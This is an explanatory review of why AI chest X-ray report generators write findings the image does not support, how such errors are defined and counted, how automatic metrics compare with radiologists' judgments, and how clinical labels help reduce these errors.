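# Hallucinated findings in automated radiology reports: why rare diseases fail and how clinical labels are used to prevent it

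## What report generators do, and what counts as a hallucinated finding

A radiology report generator is a program that takes a medical image, most often a chest X-ray, and writes the report that a radiologist would otherwise dictate. Researchers have worked on these programs since about 2015, largely because hospitals have more images than their staff can read. In the UK, the shortage of clinical radiologists was 30% in 2023 and may reach 40% by 2028, according to the review *Automated radiology report generation* (Huang, Islam and colleagues, 2026).

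Report generators write fluently, but much of what they write is false. Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RadFlag* that roughly 40% of the sentences written by even strong generators of that time contained unsupported content. A reader who has only the text cannot easily spot the false sentences, because they use the same stock phrases as the true ones.

### What a chest X-ray report contains

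A chest X-ray study usually includes a frontal view and often a side view. Air looks dark on the image, while bone, fluid and metal look light. Doctors order these studies to look for heart and lung disease and to check that a pacemaker, feeding tube or chest drain is in the right place.

According to Huang and colleagues, the European Society of Radiology recommends that a report have five parts: the reason for the referral, the technique, the findings, the impression and any advice. Report generators write the findings, the impression or both. The findings section describes everything the radiologist observed, including what they looked for and did not find. The impression summarizes this in a sentence or two, often as a ranked list of likely diagnoses, and a busy clinician may read little else.

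A lot of the text in these reports describes what is absent. "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax" is a typical line, and it can answer the referring doctor's question. But as Zhang and colleagues note, radiologists commonly leave normal results implied, so a report that does not mention the ribs generally means the ribs looked normal.

### From image to text

Nearly all generators have two main parts. An image encoder, which is a neural network, turns the image into a sequence of numerical vectors, typically one for each small patch. A text decoder then writes the report one word at a time, basing each word on the image vectors and the words already written.

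Developers train the decoder to predict the next word of reports that radiologists wrote in the past. Guo, Tahir and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Medical Report Generation*, give the usual training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t^* \mid w_1^*, \dots, w_{t-1}^*, I)$$

Here $I$ stands for the image vectors, $w_t^*$ for word number $t$ of the radiologist's report, and $T$ for the report's length. During training, the decoder receives the radiologist's preceding words at each position and assigns a probability to each possible next word. A probability of 0.9 for the true word adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. When the trained system is given a new image, there is no radiologist's report, so the decoder predicts each word from the words it has already generated, including any mistakes.

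That formula has no term for disease. The "no" in "no pneumothorax" carries the same weight as a "the", though dropping it reverses the diagnosis. *PromptMRG* (Jin, Che and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the result with two drafts for one X-ray. One closely matches the radiologist's wording but is wrong about both opacity and pneumonia, while the other uses different words and gets both right. A clinician would want the second draft, but word-by-word training gives little reason to expect a model to produce it.

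In the earliest systems both parts were fairly small. Huang and colleagues trace one starting point to 2016, when a group led by Hoo-Chang Shin joined an image-recognition network to a recurrent network, which reads and writes text in order while keeping a memory of what came before. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, later replaced the recurrent part. In most of these encoder-decoder systems, the decoder learned language from radiology reports and could write nothing else.

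Multimodal language models keep the two parts, but the part that writes the text is a large language model already trained on a vast body of general text. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CCD*, describe the usual design, in which a projection layer connects a pretrained image encoder to the language model. The projection layer converts each image vector into the format that the language model uses for words, so that the model processes image and text as one sequence.

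A newer input is the prompt, where a user can type an instruction or a question, or paste in the patient's history and the reason for the scan. This text can help the model or mislead it. Zhang, Meng and colleagues show a case in which the pasted clinical notes mention a side view and earlier X-rays, although the model has received only a single frontal image. General-purpose commercial models now accept chest X-rays too, so some of the systems tested were not built as report generators.

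### Two datasets and fourteen categories

Most of this work relies on two public collections. The larger is MIMIC-CXR, from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced it, reports 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients between 2011 and 2016. Some papers that use the released version give a lower number of patients, such as the captioning study *RTEX*, which has 64,588. All the patients had come through the emergency department, so they were sicker as a group than patients at a screening clinic.

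Radiologists wrote the MIMIC-CXR reports during ordinary care, when they had access to the reason for the examination and the patient's earlier images. The reports therefore contain comparisons that nobody could make from a single study, such as "unchanged" or "new from prior exam". Generators learn to write these comparisons too, and *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) documents models that do so even for patients with no earlier imaging.

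IU X-Ray, from Indiana University, is much smaller. Demner-Fushman, Kohli and colleagues (2016), in *Preparing a collection of radiology examinations for distribution and retrieval*, collected 3,996 reports and 8,121 images. Many papers instead cite 3,955 reports and 7,470 images, which the review *Automatic captioning for medical imaging (MIC)* explains are the figures for the final dataset. By either count, MIMIC-CXR has more than fifty times as many reports. A result on IU X-Ray alone rests on little data, especially for uncommon diseases.

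To compare reports by their medical content, researchers convert them into labels. A label schema is a fixed list of findings and the states each can take. The dominant schema for chest X-rays comes from *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar et al., 2019), which introduced a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford. After a radiologist reviewed 1,000 reports, the team chose 14 categories based on how often each observation appeared and how much it mattered clinically.

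| Category | Plain meaning |
|---|---|
| No Finding | None of the abnormalities below (devices aside) |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | Widened outline of the heart and the structures around it |
| Cardiomegaly | Enlarged heart |
| Lung Opacity | An area of lung that looks whiter than it should |
| Lung Lesion | A nodule or mass in the lung |
| Edema | Excess fluid in the lung tissue |
| Consolidation | Air spaces filled with fluid, pus or other material |
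| Pneumonia | Infection of the lung |
| Atelectasis | Lung tissue that has partly or wholly collapsed |
| Pneumothorax | Air between the lung and the chest wall |
| Pleural Effusion | Fluid between the lung and the chest wall |
| Pleural Other | Other abnormality of the lung's lining, such as thickening |
| Fracture | A broken bone, often a rib |
| Support Devices | Tubes, lines, pacemakers and similar hardware |

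Each category can be positive, negative, uncertain or blank, where blank means that the radiologist did not mention it. The categories overlap, since pneumonia usually appears as an opacity. Although pneumonia is a diagnosis that doctors make partly from symptoms, Irvin and colleagues kept it on the list to mark images that suggest infection. Findings outside the list have no labels of their own, and the labels do not record the size of an abnormality or which side of the body it is on.

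### Sorting the errors

The examples throughout come from one invented case. The chest X-ray shows a moderate left pleural effusion, a small right pneumothorax and a heart of normal size. The generator drafts: "Cardiomegaly. Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax."

"Cardiomegaly" is a *fabricated finding*, an abnormality that appears in the report but not in the image. This one would probably lead to an ultrasound of the heart, some worry for the patient and perhaps a referral. Other fabrications are more dangerous. Wang and Li (2026) point out in *HalluCXR* that an invented pneumothorax could lead a doctor to insert a chest tube into someone who does not need one.

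"No pneumothorax" is a *false denial*, because the image shows a pneumothorax and the draft explicitly rules it out. A small pneumothorax often heals with only observation, but someone has to know about it because it can grow, and quickly if the patient goes onto a ventilator. A doctor who had ordered the film to check for one would stop looking after reading this draft.

A false denial is one kind of *missed finding*, an abnormality that the image shows but the report does not assert, whether the draft denies it or leaves it out. If the generator had stopped after the effusion, it would have omitted the pneumothorax instead of denying it. The difference may matter little to the patient, because clinicians tend to assume that anything a report doesn't mention is normal. It matters more to anyone checking drafts, because they can compare a denial with the image, but an omission gives them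 no sentence to check.

The remaining statement, "Small left pleural effusion", names a real abnormality on the correct side but understates its size. This is an error of severity, and it could still harm the patient if a doctor delayed necessary drainage. Labeling the report with the 14 categories would not capture this error, because the effusion would be marked correct and only the heart and the pneumothorax would count as errors.

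Researchers disagree about which of these mistakes to call hallucinations. *DREAM* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on nuclear medicine imaging, reports that the field has no accepted definition and recommends a narrow one: a realistic-looking abnormality or artifact that the AI has added. If the AI replaces a real lesion with normal tissue, the paper classes that as a general error. However, this definition is for AI-processed images, which contain no sentences that could be true or false. A false denial in a report is more like a fabricated statement than an image defect, because it makes an explicit claim about the patient.

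Wang and Li, by contrast, list eight kinds of hallucination, including omissions, wrong locations and distorted severity. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) also counts missed findings as hallucinations, although the definition it adopts, output that the image or the patient's clinical context does not support, fits omissions badly. *ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) defines hallucinations as covering "fictional findings or critical omissions", but its detector scores the claims in a draft one at a time, so it cannot flag something the draft never mentions. The paper also counts a claim as hallucinated when the radiologist's report supports it only in part, so the "small" effusion would probably count as a hallucination too.

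Hallucination counts vary considerably with the definition used. Wang and Li tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 856 chest X-rays and counted 44,888 hallucinations. Of these, 13,542 were omissions, so excluding omissions would have lowered the total by 30%. Depending on the model, 62% to 82% of answers contained a fabrication or an omission. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* reports a similar rate, with hallucinations in 74.4% of 2,520 assessments. The two rates aren't comparable, however, because that study counted fabricated findings and misidentified scan types or body regions, and it included CT and MRI.

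The best argument for the narrow usage, which counts only fabrications, is that an omission is an ordinary detection failure, the kind any image classifier makes, and may need a different remedy. But a generator can always reduce fabrications by writing less, and an empty report contains none. When Wang and Li combined the answers of all six models, fabrication fell by up to 84.8% but omissions rose, which a count of fabrications alone would have missed.

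In this report, a *hallucinated finding* is a diagnostic statement in a generated report that the image does not support. This covers both fabricated findings and false denials. Silent omissions count as missed findings but not as hallucinated ones, while a false denial counts as both. The number of hallucinated findings is therefore hard to interpret without the number of missed ones. Errors of size and invented comparisons with earlier films are named separately. Zhang, Sambara and colleagues take a similar approach, treating "there is no pneumothorax" as unsupported when the radiologist reported one.

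All these definitions refer to the image, but almost nobody checks drafts against it. Studies instead compare drafts with the *reference report*, the radiologist's own report on the same film. Radiologists also make mistakes (Guo and colleagues cite an error rate of 3–5%), so a generator that correctly described a rib fracture the radiologist had overlooked would be marked down for fabricating it. Kozłowski (2026) therefore did not treat labels from either the generated or the reference reports as the truth about the image. That paper, *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, ended in the withdrawal of the benchmark's performance claims. The same caution about labels applies to most error rates in this field, whatever scoring rule produced them.

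A *clinical-label constraint* is any use of disease labels to keep the generated text consistent with the image, whether in training, during writing or in a check afterwards. Jin and colleagues, for instance, train a classifier to predict the state of each disease from the image and pass its predictions to the decoder before it writes. In the invented case, the decoder would start from "pneumothorax: positive" if the classifier had detected the pneumothorax.

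## How to count hallucinated and missed findings

Researchers count a generator's errors by comparing the generated report with the reference report. The result depends on choices that may not appear in a table of scores, such as how to treat statements that a finding is absent and how to average over diseases.

### From two reports to three counts

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Split each report into single findings, such as "small right pneumothorax", and record whether the report asserts or denies each one.
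2. Match the two lists, pairing findings that describe the same thing in different words.
3. Count the abnormalities that both reports assert (true findings), those that only the draft asserts (fabricated findings) and those that only the reference report asserts (missed findings).
4. Compute precision, recall and F1 from the three counts.

Writing $t$, $f$ and $m$ for the numbers of true, fabricated and missed findings, the formulas are:

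$$\text{precision} = \frac{t}{t+f} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{t}{t+m} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2t}{2t+f+m}$$

Precision is the share of abnormalities asserted in the draft that the reference report confirms, so one minus precision is the fabricated share. Recall is the share of abnormalities in the reference report that also appear in the draft. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

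Suppose the radiologist wrote "Moderate left pleural effusion. Small right pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." and the automated draft was "Cardiomegaly. Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." The effusion is a true finding, the cardiomegaly is fabricated and the pneumothorax is missed. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, and half of the abnormalities in the draft are fabricated.

A stricter matcher that does not match "small" with "moderate" would count the effusion as one fabricated finding and one missed finding, and all three scores would fall to zero.

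An evaluator also has to decide how to count the false denial, "No pneumothorax." It lowers recall but doesn't affect precision, which covers only the abnormalities a draft asserts. One minus precision therefore leaves out false denials, although they are also hallucinated findings. To include them, an evaluator has to treat every diagnostic statement as a claim. Counted this way, this draft makes three claims, two of which are false.

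*Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach. Its program compares each statement in the draft with the whole reference report and marks it as supported, contradicted or not addressed. It then compares each statement in the reference with the whole draft to find omissions. In the invented case, "Cardiomegaly" and "No pneumothorax" would both be contradicted. If the radiologist had written nothing about the heart, "Cardiomegaly" would be "not addressed", which is weaker evidence of fabrication because a radiologist may leave a slightly enlarged heart unmentioned.

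Whichever version of the fabricated share evaluators use, they also need to report recall. *MedHEval* (Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues, 2025) scored 11 models on both hallucination, where lower is better, and recall. Two medical models, CheXagent and RadFM, had nearly the same hallucination score (6.88 and 6.89), but CheXagent's recall was 34% and RadFM's was 25%.

### Averaging over diseases

A test set covers many findings, and most papers reduce them to one number. Take 1,000 films, of which 300 show a pleural effusion and 20 show a pneumothorax, and a generator with these results:

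| Finding | Films with it | Found | Missed | False claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 300 | 240 | 60 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pneumothorax | 20 | 2 | 18 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

*Micro averaging* adds up the counts for all diseases and computes one F1 from the totals. With 242 true, 68 fabricated and 78 missed findings, F1 is about 0.77. *Macro averaging* computes F1 for each disease and takes the mean, so each disease counts equally. The macro F1 is about 0.47.

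The generator misses 18 of the 20 pneumothoraces, and four out of five of its pneumothorax claims are false, even though its micro F1 of 0.77 looks fairly good. If it never mentioned pneumothorax again, it would lose two true findings and eight fabricated ones. Micro F1 would rise from 0.768 to 0.774, while macro F1 would fall to 0.40. A developer who chose between versions by micro F1 would therefore pick the one that never reports a pneumothorax. Macro F1 is noisy, however, because half of it depends on only 20 films here.

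*Example-based averaging* computes F1 for each report and then takes the mean over reports. F1 is undefined (zero divided by zero) when the film shows no findings and the draft claims none. Suppose that no film in the example has both findings and that each false claim falls on a separate film with neither. Then 242 reports score 1, another 146 score 0, and 612 have no defined score. The average is 0.85 if those 612 count as perfect, 0.62 if they are left out, and 0.24 if they count as zero. Huang, Yang and colleagues set undefined values to zero in their code.

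Two papers can therefore report "F1" scores that are calculated differently. *RadPhi-3* (2024), which presents small language models for radiology, uses the micro average over 14 disease categories. The review *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) describes the macro average as the common choice when there are several classes.

Micro F1 always equals the harmonic mean of micro precision and micro recall, so a reader can sometimes tell that a reported F1 is not a micro average. Jin and colleagues report a precision of 0.501, a recall of 0.509 and an F1 of 0.476 for their generator on MIMIC-CXR. The harmonic mean of that precision and recall is 0.505, so the 0.476 must be an average of separate F1 scores.

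### What the automatic scores measure

Matching findings by hand is impractical across thousands of reports, so evaluations use automatic scores. The oldest of these came from machine translation and text summarization, and they compare words, not findings. BLEU measures how many of the draft's words and short phrases also occur in the reference report. The most common version of ROUGE measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

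Like word-by-word training, these scores give no special weight to a word that can reverse a diagnosis. Suppose the reference report says "Heart size is normal. There is a small right pneumothorax." The draft "Heart size is normal. There is no right pneumothorax" misses the pneumothorax but shares eight of its nine words with the reference. The draft "Normal cardiac silhouette. Small pneumothorax on the right" is correct but shares only four of its eight words.

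Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, measured how often this happens using 400 pairs of reports from an existing benchmark. In half of the pairs, the second report contained an error that could change the patient's treatment. In the other half, it differed only harmlessly. For each score, they chose the cut-off that separated the two groups best. BLEU classified 19% of each group correctly, while random guessing would get about 50%, so BLEU usually gave reports with dangerous errors higher scores than reports with harmless rewording.

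Real report generators can also rank differently on wording and on disease findings. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, METransformer scored higher than their own system on BLEU for phrases of up to four words (0.124 against 0.112) but lower on F1 for diseases (0.311 against 0.476).

Label scores compare diagnoses instead. CheXbert, a language model, labels both reports for the 14 CheXpert categories, and F1 is computed from those labels. In the invented case, F1 would be 0.5, the same as the hand count. A label score ignores differences in wording, but it also misses errors that the labels don't cover. The "small" effusion counts as fully correct, and a fabricated hiatal hernia would not lower the score unless it changed one of the 14 labels. When F1 covers only positive labels, a report that says "no pneumothorax" scores the same as one that doesn't mention the pneumothorax.

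RadGraph can also detect a wrong location or a finding outside the 14 categories. It turns each report into a network of entities (anatomical structures and observations) with links such as "located at" between them. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) explains that the score is the average of one F1 for the entities and another for the links. The score doesn't weight errors by importance, so a mismatch between "small" and "moderate" can lower it as much as an invented disease. Papers use the name RadGraph for several scores, and *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) distinguishes the current standard from a looser variant that older papers used. RadCliQ, another common score, uses regression to combine several of these measures and predict how many errors radiologists would count.

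The newer approach is to give both reports to a large language model and have it list the errors. *GREEN* (2024), an early example, counts errors in six categories: false findings, missing findings, wrong location, wrong severity, comparisons that the reference report does not make, and omitted changes since an earlier film. It also separates clinically significant errors from insignificant ones. RadFact, from the developers of the MAIRA-2 generator, breaks both reports into single findings and checks whether each one follows from the other report, without grading importance. *CRIMSON* (2026) weights each error by its clinical consequence, but it considers only abnormal findings, so it would overlook a report that omitted "no pulmonary embolism" for a scan ordered to look for one.

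*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, September 2026) is the most detailed method. It follows the hand procedure closely, but a language model reads the reports. The model first extracts the findings, including normal ones, from each report separately and assigns each finding a level of urgency. It then matches the two lists. Finally, fixed rules and the model together grade every matched pair on ten attributes, such as side, severity and certainty.

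RadMatch would pair "No pneumothorax" with "Small right pneumothorax" and count one reversed finding, instead of an omission plus an unsupported claim. It would give that error the urgency of the pneumothorax, even though the denial alone would rank as routine. RadMatch treats any finding the reference report doesn't mention as absent, so an extra abnormality in the generated report counts as an error, but an extra normal statement does not.

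### How closely the scores agree with radiologists

Researchers test a score by having radiologists count the errors in a set of drafts, then checking whether the score ranks the drafts in a similar order. They usually measure the agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares the two rankings on every pair of drafts. It is 1 when the rankings agree on every pair and about 0 when they are unrelated.

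Corbière and colleagues compared many scores on several sets of reports. ReXVal has 50 reference reports, each paired with four reports from other patients. RadEvalExpert has 624 drafts from three generators. The RadMatch team built the third set in the table, which consists of CT reports. A clinically significant error is one that would change the patient's treatment or follow-up.

| Score | ReXVal, all errors | RadEvalExpert, significant errors | CT, significant errors |
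|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| A second radiologist | 0.81 | no figure | 0.40 |

The older scores look respectable on ReXVal but close to useless on RadEvalExpert, the set that contains generated text. Part of the ReXVal result comes from length, because a longer report has more room for errors. Corbière and colleagues found that counting the words in the draft, with no reference report, reaches 0.59 on ReXVal.

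Huang, Yang and colleagues found a similar effect when they counted the findings in both reports. On RadEvalExpert, that count tracked radiologists' error totals better than GREEN did (0.26 against 0.18), and the team's own judge reached 0.40. A score therefore needs to beat a plain count before its agreement with radiologists means much.

The RadMatch team built the CT set as well as the metric, so its scores there deserve some suspicion. But Huang, Yang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, also ran RadMatch on 200 of the RadEvalExpert drafts. RadMatch scored 0.49 for significant errors, and their method scored 0.26.

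Language-model judges often treat harmless differences as serious. In the test by Lu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 flagged 98.5% of the dangerous errors but passed only 42.5% of the harmless variations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better overall, flagging 91.5% of the errors and passing 84% of the variations. Splitting the task into finding the differences and then grading them helped some models and hurt others. The judges are good at catching false denials. The judge used by Huang, Yang and colleagues caught 92% of the test sentences in which a present finding had been changed to an absent one.

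Ranking drafts correctly is also easier than counting their errors. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges' error counts with those of radiologists in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*. Most judges overcounted when radiologists had marked fewer than six significant errors in a report, and undercounted when there were more. The team then took correct reports and planted one to three errors of a single type in each. The judges' counts correlated strongly with the number of planted false findings (τ of 0.87 to 0.91) and less strongly with the number of missing findings (0.74 to 0.75). They undercounted when a report lacked more than one finding. Judges therefore probably undercount missed findings for the generators that miss the most.

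The choice of language model as judge also changes the totals. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with several models that agreed about equally well with radiologists. On the same RadEvalExpert drafts, the average number of significant errors per report ranged from 2.16 to 2.63, depending on the model. Error rates from two papers that used different judges are therefore not directly comparable, even if both used RadMatch.

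A more elaborate procedure does not guarantee better agreement either. Asking the same language model once for the number of significant errors did about as well as the full RadMatch procedure on most of the sets. The full procedure also records each error, so a radiologist can check it. Three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies and confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. They disagreed more often about importance, downgrading 25 of the 100 errors it had rated significant. They could see RadMatch's answers while they reviewed, which may have made them more likely to agree.

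### Which fabrications matter

The CT experiment helps in interpreting a count of fabricated findings. Corbière and colleagues took 100 CT reports, half of the chest and half of the abdomen and pelvis, and had a language model write three altered versions of each. Each version contained zero to seven planted errors, all intended to be clinically significant. Four radiologists marked the versions, with two independent readers for each, without knowing which errors the model had planted.

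The radiologists logged 1,582 errors, 57% of them hallucinated findings. They rated only 29% of all errors as significant, and 71% of the hallucinated findings as insignificant. Corbière and colleagues take this to mean that an added finding is often benign. It could also mean that the language model was a poor judge of what would worry a radiologist. The planted errors may not resemble those that report generators make, and the radiologists compared texts without judging the scans. Still, the result is a reason not to use a raw count of hallucinated findings as a measure of harm.

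RadMatch's count of significant errors gives a more useful comparison. Corbière and colleagues compared ten chest X-ray models with a baseline that gives every patient the same normal report. On MIMIC-CXR, the baseline had 2.53 significant errors per study, nearly all missed findings. Only three models did better, and the best, CheXagent-2, had 2.08. About 46% of the significant findings in CheXagent-2's drafts were unsupported or seriously wrong, and the drafts failed to convey about half of the significant findings in the reference reports.

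Older scores can hide this weakness or exaggerate it. On CT-RATE, a chest CT dataset, the fixed normal report ranked first by ROUGE, ahead of all 11 models that had processed the scans. It ranked last by CheXbert F1, because it never identifies a disease, and third by RadMatch's count of significant errors.

### What the reference report leaves out

All of these scores treat the radiologist's text as correct. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by having radiologists judge reports against the images. The radiologists accepted a report only if every clinically relevant part was correct. They rejected 30 of the 97 original reports (31%) and 61% of the 970 drafts that a generator had written for the same studies.

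The team also measured how well 14 automatic scores correlated with these judgments, but used a different correlation measure from Kendall's τ, so the numbers are not directly comparable with those in the table. The correlation was 0.70 for GREEN, 0.37 for RadGraph F1 and 0.27 for BLEU. For CheXbert F1, which earlier work had used to decide which drafts were acceptable, it was −0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study covers one generator, and the 97 cases were those the radiologists finished in the time available, not a random sample.

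Without rechecking the images, nobody can tell which "fabricated" findings are real ones the radiologist left out, but one can calculate how many there would have to be to change a result. Corbière and colleagues did this for the CT models that scored worse than the fixed normal report. For the best model to match that report, 43% of its unsupported claims would have to be harmless on one chest set and 69% on one abdominal set. If the claims were true findings the radiologist had omitted, about half as many would be enough, because the fixed report would then have missed them. Shares that large still seem unlikely, so the models' low scores on these two sets probably reflect real errors. On a second abdominal set, only 3% would have to be harmless, so the result could easily be reversed.

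Some judges count it as an error when a draft omits a comparison with an earlier film, such as the "new" in "new left effusion", even if the generator had only the current film. Corbière and colleagues found that this added at most 0.11 errors per report to their CT results, about 2% of the total. Label scores, by contrast, give "unchanged left effusion" full credit even when the generator had no earlier film and made up the comparison. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* finds that the common metrics generally overlook changes over time.

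Radiologists also disagree with one another, more on some questions than on others. In the CT experiment, two radiologists agreed closely on the number of hallucinated findings in a draft (τ of 0.82), less on the total number of errors (0.69), and much less on the number of significant errors (0.40). For overall quality, *RadJEPA* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement between two people who graded 500 drafts from 0 to 5.

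RadMatch's 0.45 on significant CT errors is higher than the 0.40 agreement between two radiologists, but this does not make it a better judge than a radiologist. Radiologists agree so loosely that a single reader's count is a noisy target. Showing that one score is better than another would take several readers for every draft.

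## Why generators write findings the image does not support

Some errors in a generated report come from images that are hard to read, and a radiologist might make them too. Others come from how generators learn to write, and these are the errors developers can hope to remove.

### Common phrases and rare findings

The training loss has one term for each word of the radiologist's report, and very few of those words depend on any one finding. Take a report of 60 words, about the average length that generators write for MIMIC-CXR. Its loss splits into two sums:

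$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in F} \log P(w_t^* \mid \dots) \; - \sum_{t \notin F} \log P(w_t^* \mid \dots)$$

Here $F$ is the set of positions where the right word depends on whether the patient has a pneumothorax. It may contain only one position, the first word of "No pneumothorax" or "Small pneumothorax". The other 59 terms reward the decoder for predicting words that don't depend on whether the patient has one.

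A rough calculation shows how little incentive a decoder has to detect a rare finding. In the MIMIC-CXR test set, 75 of 3,858 samples (about 2%) are positive for pneumothorax. Suppose that every report states whether pneumothorax is present, and that a decoder ignores the image and always gives "present" a probability of 2%. Its loss is 3.9 on each report with a pneumothorax and 0.02 on each report without one, or about 0.1 per report on average. Perfect detection would therefore reduce the loss by only about 0.1 per report.

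Now suppose radiologists have four equally common ways of writing that there is no pneumothorax. A decoder that cannot predict which one comes next has a loss of $\ln 4$, about 1.4, or 14 times as much. But radiologists tend to keep to one style within a report, so a decoder can use the earlier words to predict the wording. It can therefore lower its loss much faster by learning house style than by learning to detect pneumothoraces.

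The loss is lowest when the decoder gives every word its true probability for that image, so in principle a decoder trained perfectly on unlimited data would still report the pneumothorax correctly. Real training stops well short of that. It reliably produces a strong *language prior*, the text the decoder would write from the statistics of past reports without the image.

The way generators choose words strengthens the effect of the prior. Many radiology models write the most probable word at each step. If the image raises the probability of a pneumothorax from 2% to 30%, the most probable statement is still "No pneumothorax", so the draft rules out a pneumothorax without expressing any uncertainty, even if the patient has one.

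To measure how strongly generators favor common phrases, Jin and colleagues counted how often the ten most frequent phrases of four to seven words in the MIMIC-CXR training reports appeared in generated reports. Their baseline generator wrote these phrases about twice as often as a version whose decoder also received predicted diagnoses, although the two wrote reports of similar length. The difference was much smaller on IU X-Ray, where the generated reports averaged 35 words, perhaps because short reports leave less room for stock phrases.

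A stock phrase can be true, so the count alone doesn't prove that the extra phrases were errors. One example shows how the habit produces fabricated findings. The radiologist had described an enlarged heart, mild edema and some atelectasis in a patient with several tubes. The baseline's draft mentioned the support devices, then fluid around both lungs, then a standard warning about possible pneumonia. Such passages are common in reports on very sick patients, but the radiologist had reported neither the fluid nor the pneumonia.

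### Generators that underuse the image

A generator could also be wrong because its image encoder misses the disease. To test this, Jin and colleagues trained an ordinary disease classifier on the same MIMIC-CXR images and compared it with five generators published in 2023. The generators had F1 scores for diseases between 0.31 and 0.45, and the classifier beat most of them by a wide margin. The images therefore contained diagnostic information that was missing from the generated reports.

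The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because it trains on the same kind of labels that the F1 score uses, while a generator learns from whole reports. But a similar gap appeared in a test that did not score written reports. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems on whether a particular finding was present. A simple classifier built on the features of a pretrained image encoder had the best balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on present and absent findings), 68.5%. The three multimodal language models that made real use of the image did worse, with the weakest at 62.3%.

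Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfCue*, looked for where a generator loses information about abnormalities in chest CT scans. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect each of 18 abnormalities from the generator's internal activations. They scored the probes at each stage of the generator by AUROC, the chance that a scan with the abnormality scores higher than one without it (0.5 is guessing).

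The probes reached 0.848 on the image encoder's output and between 0.839 and 0.848 at every layer tested inside the language model, but the finished reports reached only 0.739. The drop was similar with a different image encoder (0.100) and with a larger language model (0.112). So the information is present throughout the network but is lost when the decoder turns it into words.

Part of this drop may be unavoidable. A probe gives each scan a graded score, while a report mostly lists findings as present or absent, and reducing graded scores to yes or no lowers AUROC even if the decoder uses all the information it has. But some of the loss is avoidable. When Liang and colleagues further trained the generator to read the probe's predictions as text, the F1 of its reports rose from 0.395 to 0.430. Even then, the reports mentioned an average of 2.0 abnormalities per scan, some of them wrong,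 when 3.4 were present. The gap between probe and report was widest for the six rarest abnormalities.

The errors in that experiment are mostly missed findings. Tests that remove the image show how much a generator can write without any evidence. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision–Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave generators either the real film or a blank image for 2,347 MIMIC-CXR studies and scored the reports with the inverse of RadCliQ, where higher is better. The paper's own model, CheXLoc, scored 0.434 lower without the film. The others scored between 0.019 and 0.235 lower, so for some of them the film hardly affected the score.

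CheXLoc scored 1.226 with real films, so it must have scored about 0.79 with blank ones. That is higher than the 0.694 that MAIRA-2, a much larger generator, scored with real films. CheXLoc is designed to use the patient's clinical notes, which the test apparently left in place, and this may have helped. Still, the result shows how much credit a report can earn from stock phrasing and normal findings.

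Liu and colleagues also show that, given one blank image, five of ten models wrote a normal report and the other five described abnormalities. The paper calls a normal report reasonable because a blank image contains no evidence of disease, but it contains no evidence of health either. "No pneumothorax" is as unsupported there as "small pneumothorax", and a doctor who received a normal report after a failed upload would have no way of knowing that the report was unsupported.

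A subtler test removes only the diseased area. In one case, Liu and colleagues blacked out the region containing a pneumothorax, and MAIRA-2 still reported it. The model may have produced the finding without evidence, but the black patch at the top of the lung might itself have resembled a pneumothorax, because air is dark on an X-ray.

Swapping films avoids that problem because every image is real. Lotfinia and colleagues kept each question fixed and replaced the film with another patient's. A correct answer should change if the new patient had the opposite diagnosis and stay the same if the new patient had the same diagnosis. For each system, the table covers only the questions it answered correctly with the original film.

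| System | Answers changed, same diagnosis | Answers changed, opposite diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 24% | 54% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier on image features | 18% | 60% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the diagnosis stayed the same as when it changed, so the changes carried no information about the diagnosis. The first three models did respond to the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the image showed the opposite.

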